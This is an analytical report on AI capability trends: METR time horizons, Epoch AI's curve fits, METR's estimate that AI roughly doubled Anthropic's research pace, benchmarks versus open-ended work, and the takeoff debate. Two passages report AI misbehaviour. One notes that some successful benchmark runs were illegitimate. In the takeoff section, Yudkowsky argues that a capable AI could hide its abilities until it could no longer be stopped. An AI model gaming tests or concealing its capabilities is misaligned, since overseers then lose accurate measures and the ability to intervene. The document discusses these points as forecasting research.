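METR's growth rates depend heavily on the period used to fit the trend. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. In January 2026 METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which recalculated the trend after adding longer tasks and dropping flawed ones.

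| Period of the fit (January 2026) | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The 89-day doubling time covers the shortest period and the fewest models. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time on METR's current fit as 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), or a little over four months, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate of 4 to 4.5 months. The 129-day figure is not evidence of a slowdown from 89 days, because it nearly matches the January figure for the period since 2023 and probably covers the same years.

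The ECI and the time horizon give similar estimates of both the old pace and the new one. If a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 ECI points, the old pace of just under 8 points a year means a doubling roughly every eight months, and the new pace of 15 points a year means one every four months. This agreement is partly circular, because the conversion is based on models released in the same years.

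The doubling time also seems to change little when METR's human timings are wrong. METR treats each task's length as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose length METR had estimated. Counting the failed attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect their rate of growth.

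METR's estimate of the doubling time could still be too long. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, which would make the newest models' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Time horizons provide little evidence about the pace during 2026. Metavert notes that METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a horizon. In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

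### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A straight line fitted to recent data will often be steeper than one fitted to older data by chance alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared several curves by how well each predicted later results that were not used to fit it.

The researchers used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. They fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is capability, t is time and the other letters are constants.

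| Curve | Formula | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant for each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
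| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

For the ECI, the first round used only results up to June 2024. The researchers fitted each curve to those results, used it to predict the later ones, and recorded the errors. They then added one more observation and repeated this until the data ran out. They measured the errors for the next release and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided in advance that the six-month error would be the main test. A longer test would have been closer to real forecasting, but the data cover too few years.

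The researchers also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only the models that set a record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series. In one, capability rises gradually between records, so that more frequent releases are not mistaken for faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

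Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index better than any alternative tested, including a single straight line. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Several other accelerating curves did almost as well. To test the ranking, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. More than one accelerating curve passed on each measure, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

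Six months of data is too little to tell whether progress is still accelerating or has settled at the 2025 rate. Suppose the ECI frontier gained 8 points in 2023, 11.5 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. A quadratic trend with those gains predicts 18.5 points for 2026 and 22 for 2027, while a straight line at the 2025 rate predicts 15 for each year. The two forecasts differ by only 1.3 points after the first six months, which is less than the typical error of a single measurement. By the end of 2027 they differ by 10.5 points, or more than eight months of progress at the 2025 rate. The study is therefore good evidence that the pace rose after 2024, but weak evidence on whether it has kept rising.

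The reasoning split also relies on hindsight. In June 2024 nobody outside the laboratories had a reason to sort models into these two groups, since OpenAI did not release o1 until that September. The split is better evidence of when the pace changed than of why, because, as Epoch AI points out, companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months.

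Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on work under such tight limits. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so a real change could have gone undetected.

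The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. If reinforcement learning caused the 2024 acceleration, the acceleration should be largest in these fields. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

### Mythos Preview and the estimates that followed

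In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's AECI trend. One analysis described the advance in its title as *over eight months of progress in two*, which is about four times the normal pace. It calculated that the 80% time horizon would now double every one to two months if it had sped up as much, compared with every three to four months on the trend since 2024. Anthropic attributed the gain to its human researchers' work but would not give details.

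The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the old line, and no later estimate came close to a fourfold pace. In August Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the confidential version of that report as less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR later calculated from the confidential version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

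Anthropic's system cards, which describe the tests of each new model, contained further estimates that autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's small models. METR's estimate in November was 1.9. According to Zvi, the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding recent unreleased models to the same series, so it does not mean that progress sped up during those weeks.

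Anthropic's August statement described how much AI speeds up the company's research, whereas the AECI slope measures how fast the models' scores rise, whatever the reason. The slope would also steepen if the company hired more researchers or found a better training method.

Zvi accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. A combination of a jump and acceleration is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, an informal forum post, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways with help from Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the points quite well. Mythos models are a larger class than Anthropic's Opus models, so their arrival could have caused a one-time rise in scores, and Anthropic's internal use of Mythos could then have sped up later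 work.

If part of the past year's gain came from the larger model class, the next year's gain will be smaller than METR's slope implies, unless Anthropic moves to a larger class again.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on its assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published it on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

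The most useful data concerned unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR dated such models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, to place them on the same timeline as the released models.

In dprkay's reading of the chart, two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of roughly 29 points a year. The unreleased models were useful to METR mainly because they extended the series and filled gaps between releases.

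METR did not test any of these models, and according to Brinsa it neither requested nor received access to them, so the scores are Anthropic's own. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range reflects the team's judgement of all the evidence, while the narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies only to the AECI slope.

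METR had not expected this result. It explains that a large acceleration would be surprising because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). According to Zvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR changed its mind after seeing the data, which makes the conclusion somewhat more credible, though the team still disagreed internally.

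METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before, and steady growth in one input does not explain a doubling of the pace. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the effects are additive, progress without AI assistance would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

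The evidence about AI assistance is partly anecdotal. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try many more. In informal Slack polls, employees reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

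A twelvefold gain in programming speed can produce a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose an experiment takes one day to program and one day to run. If programming becomes 12 times faster, the whole experiment takes 1.08 days instead of two, so the researcher completes only 1.85 times as many. The gain in capability could be smaller still if the additional experiments are less promising than those researchers would have chosen anyway.

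Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the roughly 100-page report. METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. An outsider with the full report might therefore reach a different conclusion.

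Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed on November 6, he said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

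### How firm is the factor of 1.9?

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Brinsa reports that the estimate moves between 1.1 and 2.9 when METR changes its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The weakness of any capability scale without a natural unit is that the trend depends on how far apart in difficulty the tasks are assumed to be. If the hardest tasks are closer together than assumed in the main analysis, solving more of them is a smaller advance, and the recent part of the curve flattens. At 1.1, almost no acceleration would remain. The scores of recent models do not show which assumption is right, so the case for a doubling depends partly on the interviews and on the evidence that Anthropic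 redacted.

The factor is a ratio, so it depends as much on the rate of progress before October 2025 as on the rate after it. If scores now rise by 29 points a year, a factor of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the earlier rate were 20, the same recent progress would give a factor of 1.45. METR's caution about unusually slow early growth is therefore important. A NewsBreak report by Chan and Huamani (2026) mentions another of METR's caveats, that Anthropic may have understated its previous progress.

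METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers and found a factor of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two interpretations. Anthropic's early scores may be too low, which would make its factor of 1.9 too high. Alternatively, competitors may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Since competitors held most of the early records, this would inflate the early scores in the combined series and make it understate later growth. For a forecast of the whole frontier, 1.4 is the safer starting point, since 1.9 describes only one company.

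METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and research is still becoming more automated. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Catching up, spending and easier progress

A company can improve unusually fast because it is catching up. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year and a company that starts 8 points behind catches up in one year. Its models gain 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the frontier's gain, although the frontier has not sped up. The company may also need fewer resources than the leader did, because it already knows which methods work.

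Anthropic's history partly fits the explanation that it was catching up. OpenAI set ten of the 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead only in the quarter ending in June 2026. The public frontier rose at an almost unchanged average pace over the same period. Catching up explains less of Anthropic's later progress, because the company was by then at or near the front. The gains of Models 2, 3 and 4 in the summer and autumn of 2026 are therefore the most important evidence against this explanation.

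Higher spending is another possible cause. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and Todd points out that more revenue means more money for compute. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and the experiments that precede a large training run. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

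Progress may also have become easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which delivered more progress for the same research effort. He still thinks AI assistance played a large role, and he has shortened his forecasts. But if reinforcement learning produced part of the speed-up, the pace could fall once companies have used up its easiest applications, even if AI keeps helping researchers.

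These causes have different consequences for the next few quarters. A company that has caught up can no longer gain by closing the gap. Spending can keep rising only while investors and customers pay for it. Help from AI should increase as the models improve, unless something else starts to limit research. METR's rough estimate of 80% for AI's share is the only published one that draws on Anthropic's internal data, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

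All of these explanations depend on the scores measuring the right thing. The AECI, like the ECI, gives most weight to tasks that a computer can check, and METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work. OpenAI's internal data give a reason for caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

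## Do benchmark trends carry over to open-ended work?

Open-ended work has a goal, method or standard of success that nobody has fully specified in advance. Benchmarks contain little of it, and AI systems usually do worse on it. Forecasts based on benchmark trends can therefore overestimate performance on open-ended work, even if it improves at the same pace as benchmark results. If it improves more slowly, the forecasts can also overestimate its rate of improvement.

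Suppose the 80% time horizon on a benchmark is 8 hours and doubles every four months, while the 80% horizon on real work is 15 minutes. The table shows two ways this could continue.

| 80% time horizon | Now | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Real work, same pace | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Real work, half the pace | 15 minutes | 42 minutes | 2 hours |

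If real work improves at the same pace as the benchmark, the benchmark result is always 32 times too high. A forecaster can correct for this by dividing by 32, or by assuming that real work lags by 20 months. If real work improves at half the benchmark's pace, the result is 256 times too high after two years and the error keeps growing, so no fixed correction will work.

### Why benchmark tasks are unusually tidy

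Benchmark designers need tasks they can give to any model and score in the same way. Lee points out that this favours tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a workplace, one task often depends on another, the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be. No task involves working or competing with other agents, few require a model to conserve a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes heavily.

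Training also favours tasks whose answers a program can check, because reinforcement learning works best on them. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, which may take months to confirm. Automatic scoring does not guarantee faster progress, though. Progress on WeirdML, which is scored automatically, did not speed up after 2024.

Some benchmark successes are also illegitimate. Metavert reports that METR put the share at 16% or more when it reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours.

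In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that even a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years, while METR's tasks take a day or two at most. That is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any 16-hour job, but it doesn't show that other abilities are improving more slowly.

### What OpenAI and Google measured in their own work

In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers gave AI agents from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI said that it now had an "automated research intern" that could carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks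 estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 40 and have uncertain outcomes on 20, this method gives a success rate of 50%. If all the uncertain tasks were failures, the true rate would be 40%. Open-ended tasks are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the method probably underrepresents them.

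In November OpenAI extended the series to October and reported how often agents succeeded on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Google had published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He calculates that estimates based on the ECI and METR's time horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

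The two multiples imply benchmark horizons of 8.8 hours for OpenAI (33 times 16 minutes) and about 6.2 hours for Google (41 times 9 minutes). These may differ because the companies' models have different ECI scores, and a gap of 2 to 3 points would account for the difference. But both values are converted from ECI scores, not measured. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and about 27 times Google's. Newer models should have longer horizons, so the true multiples are probably higher than 15 and 27, but nobody has measured them.

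Much of the gap may arise because METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to a project, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the company's code. Naam accepts that an expert can be up to ten times as fast, which would reduce his multiples to as little as 3.3 and 4.1. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing by 18 would reduce the multiples to about 2, and dividing by 5 would reduce them to about 7 and 8. This correction is right only if the companies' estimates of human time are for an expert who knows the project rather than a newcomer.

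A constant ratio between experts and newcomers would not slow the trend. At METR's current doubling time of 129 days, even 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would delay it by 21 and 23 months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth overcomes such gaps quickly. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, which he infers from the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% length from June to October.

### Did the trend slow down, or only the 80% length?

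According to OpenAI's published rates, agents succeeded at 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, but at only 23% of tasks half as long in March. This suggests, roughly, that the length of task they could complete at success rates in this range more than doubled in seven months.

METR's formula gives a fuller estimate. The calculation below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints) as the task lengths for the two groups and fits a curve through each month's two success rates.

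| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

METR's doubling time would give growth of about 3.2 times over seven months. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI. At 5 points per doubling, that would give growth of 3.8 times over seven months. The 50% length therefore grew somewhat more slowly than expected from the benchmarks, and the 80% length hardly grew at all.

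The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the March rate for the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the 80% length for March would have been 9 minutes, and it would have grown by a factor of 1.9. The growth factor for the 50% length would have changed less, from 2.6 to 3.1. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment.

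Impossible requests also affect the 80% length more than the 50% length. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as October's, this would divide the 80% length by almost three and the 50% length by only 1.4. The trend does not change if the share of impossible requests stays the same, but if researchers become less careful about what they ask for, the 80% length can stagnate while the models improve.

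The tasks have almost certainly changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that each researcher ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 80% on routine tasks and from 20% to 40% on difficult ones. If the share of routine tasks falls from three quarters to one quarter, the overall success rate stays at 50%. Sorting tasks by length does not remove this problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

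The bias can also exaggerate improvement. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. They may have learned which tasks suit the agents and kept the rest for themselves. A company could test for this by giving every new model the same sample of old requests, with the original files and instructions, and having researchers judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

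Success rates don't divide simply between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. If only ease of checking mattered, agents should succeed more often at code than at communication. Differences in task length and in how demanding the researchers were may partly explain these results, but a program that has to run inside a large company's systems can clearly be harder to write than a benchmark's programming tasks.

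### Messy tasks and other fields

A controlled test can keep the tasks fixed while the models change. In their original work on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 "messiness" features. A task is messier if, for example, mistakes are irreversible, each attempt uses up a limited resource, or success is hard to judge. They then compared the messier half with the tidier half.

Models did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are closer to real work. He is right that success rates were low, at least for the models of early 2025. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves, which matters more for a forecast.

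The finding comes from tasks with a limited range of messiness. They scored 3.2 out of 16 on average and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Equal progress on tidy and slightly messy tasks is encouraging for forecasters, but very messy work may not improve at the same pace.

METR later looked beyond software, at nine benchmarks in scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and described the rates of improvement as generally similar to its original doubling time of seven months. This weakens the objection that only programming has improved quickly. However, most of these benchmarks still have a fixed goal and an agreed way of scoring, so they don't test whether the trend extends to open-ended work.

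The choice of tasks can change the trend even within software. METR (2026) acknowledged that its January update probably reflected "a slightly different underlying trend", and a suite with many more open-ended tasks could change the trend more.

METR's update of November 20, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. The models did much worse on the tasks that depend on judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

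A result of zero measures current performance but not how fast models are improving. The designs may have been far from useful or may have lacked one good idea, and the next model could score zero again or suddenly succeed, as models did on ARC-AGI-3. Scoring arguments is a more promising basis for a trend because a model can approach human performance gradually. METR (2026) had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and repeating such a test on each new model would show how fast judgement is improving.

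### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software projects allow a direct comparison between an automatic check and a human standard. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pieces of AI-written code and decide whether they would add each one to their project. The code was written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that also has faulty tests. The maintainers reviewed 47 pieces of human-written code in the same way. The projects had already accepted this code, but the maintainers could not rely on that earlier decision.

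The maintainers approved only 68% of the human code, so METR used that rate as the standard for the models. After this adjustment, the models' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests. About half of the AI code that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some of it was poorly written or broke other parts of the program, and some failed at its main purpose.

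The approval rate also rose 9.6 percentage points less per year than the test score. This is some of the most direct evidence that progress is slower when people judge the work. METR calls it only suggestive, since it comes from a few models and four reviewers. The models had no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code and submit it again. That probably makes the gap between the approval rate and the test score too large, and it could make the difference in their growth rates either too large or too small.

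Another way to avoid artificial scoring is to measure how much AI helps people with work they would be doing anyway. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR studied 16 experienced developers as they worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

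METR started a larger trial later in 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the change among returning developers suggests that the tools had become more useful.

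METR considered the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tasks that would have shown the largest time savings were therefore the most likely to be missing. As AI becomes more useful, a trial that requires people to work without it becomes harder to run, and its results can understate the trend.

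Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR doubts that the effect is so large, with good reason, since developers in its first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

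### Whole projects and new research

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, noted that AI could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests a broader range of remote work. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis, took people 29 hours on average. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work.

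The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded at 1.7%. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about three hours on METR's tasks. With a steepness of 0.6, METR's formula would predict that it succeeds at about 12% of 29-hour tasks, about seven times its actual rate on the projects. Unclear goals may not be the main reason for the difference, because many of the projects involve images, video or three-dimensional models. The launch scores are a starting point for measuring a trend, but they predate all the 2026 models and so cannot show how well current agents would do.

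Research can be open-ended even when the result is easy to measure. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contestants have to find their own improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR compared the cost of progress by people and by AI. METR concluded from interviews and an AI model's estimates that people needed about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, to speed up training by 1%.

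The models started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that the best model was cheaper than people only for budgets up to $3,300. The newer models were clearly better, but their gains were too small to establish a rate of growth. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle be used, though many were not very original.

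In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tasks without a fixed target. The tasks were research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results in both case studies. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that agents can carry out experiments without producing research that experts accept.

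OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. According to Infobae, the pretraining researchers said people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although AI helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

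## What could make general intelligence leave the trend?

Extending a trend assumes whatever produced it will keep working in the same way. Some researchers expect AI to rise above its trend, because general ability may cross a threshold or AI may take over the research that improves it. Others expect the trend to flatten, or a different kind of system to start a new one.

### Sudden or gradual change

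In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI would develop. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventors improved many technologies over decades and no single moment changed everything. Yudkowsky expected human-like AI to far surpass human ability within hours to a few years of being built, through more computing power and the AI's own contributions.

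Hanson thought that the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely. Paul Christiano later defended the gradual view with other arguments and made it testable. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be very fast by modern standards. He gave a fast takeoff a probability of roughly 30%.

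His main argument is that a slightly worse version of a useful thing is usually easier to make. If many people are trying to make it, someone will produce the worse version first, and each advance will improve only a little on the last. He accepts that a neglected field can jump, as Go did with AlphaGo. But when a field attracts more money and people, they find the easy gains sooner and big surprises become rarer. By the same reasoning, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it, and progress should already have sped up before the excellent one arrives.

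Yudkowsky replies that a precursor can have nearly all the parts of an invention and almost none of its effect. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not slightly slower planes. He grants that some quantity will always turn out to have risen smoothly, but people may identify it only afterwards. Suppose a machine's intelligence triples every year on a scale nobody has yet discovered. Researchers publish a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the growth rate is the same.

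He also doubts that public measures would give much warning. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after they work, so the early stages may barely show up in economic data. A capable AI that wanted to avoid interference could also hide its abilities until people could no longer stop it. Its test scores would then stay on trend while its real ability rose.

### Evolution, chain reactions and aircraft

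Human evolution is one of Yudkowsky's main examples. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics, engineering and spacecraft. Natural selection favoured people who could make hand axes and outwit each other, yet the same kind of brain could later design nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can open up many fields at once.

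Christiano answers that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at science and technology, but natural selection did not favor those changes because they did little for survival at the time. He expects AI companies to find such improvements early and one by one, because they are looking for them. Yudkowsky objects that evolution never selected humans for nuclear engineering either, which suggests to him that the skills that make up general ability develop together. Evolution offers only one example of such a leap, so it can show that one is possible but not how likely one is in AI.

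Nuclear chain reactions have a precise threshold. In a pile of uranium, each fission releases neutrons that cause k further fissions on average. If k is below 1, a single fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) fissions, counting itself. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky notes that an hour before the first self-sustaining reaction, the pile in Chicago could almost sustain one. Anyone who measured the rising totals could have calculated k and seen it approach 1, but someone who waited for the pile to produce useful power would have had no such warning.

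The history of technology offers evidence for both men's views. AI Impacts looked at 38 historical trends that seemed likely to contain breaks, and found ten events that caused large, well-supported breaks. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aircraft were already faster than ships, and their range had grown step by step, but none had been able to carry enough fuel for the distance. When one could, the record time for a crossing fell at once from several days to less than one.

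In this debate, Christiano is usually talking about performance on tasks that many people are trying to improve, while Yudkowsky is usually talking about consequences, which may depend on the last missing part. They also define a field differently. AI as a whole is crowded, but a new method may come from a few people whom everyone else ignores. After a leap, one person could therefore say that a crowded field had jumped, and another that the jump came from a neglected part of it.

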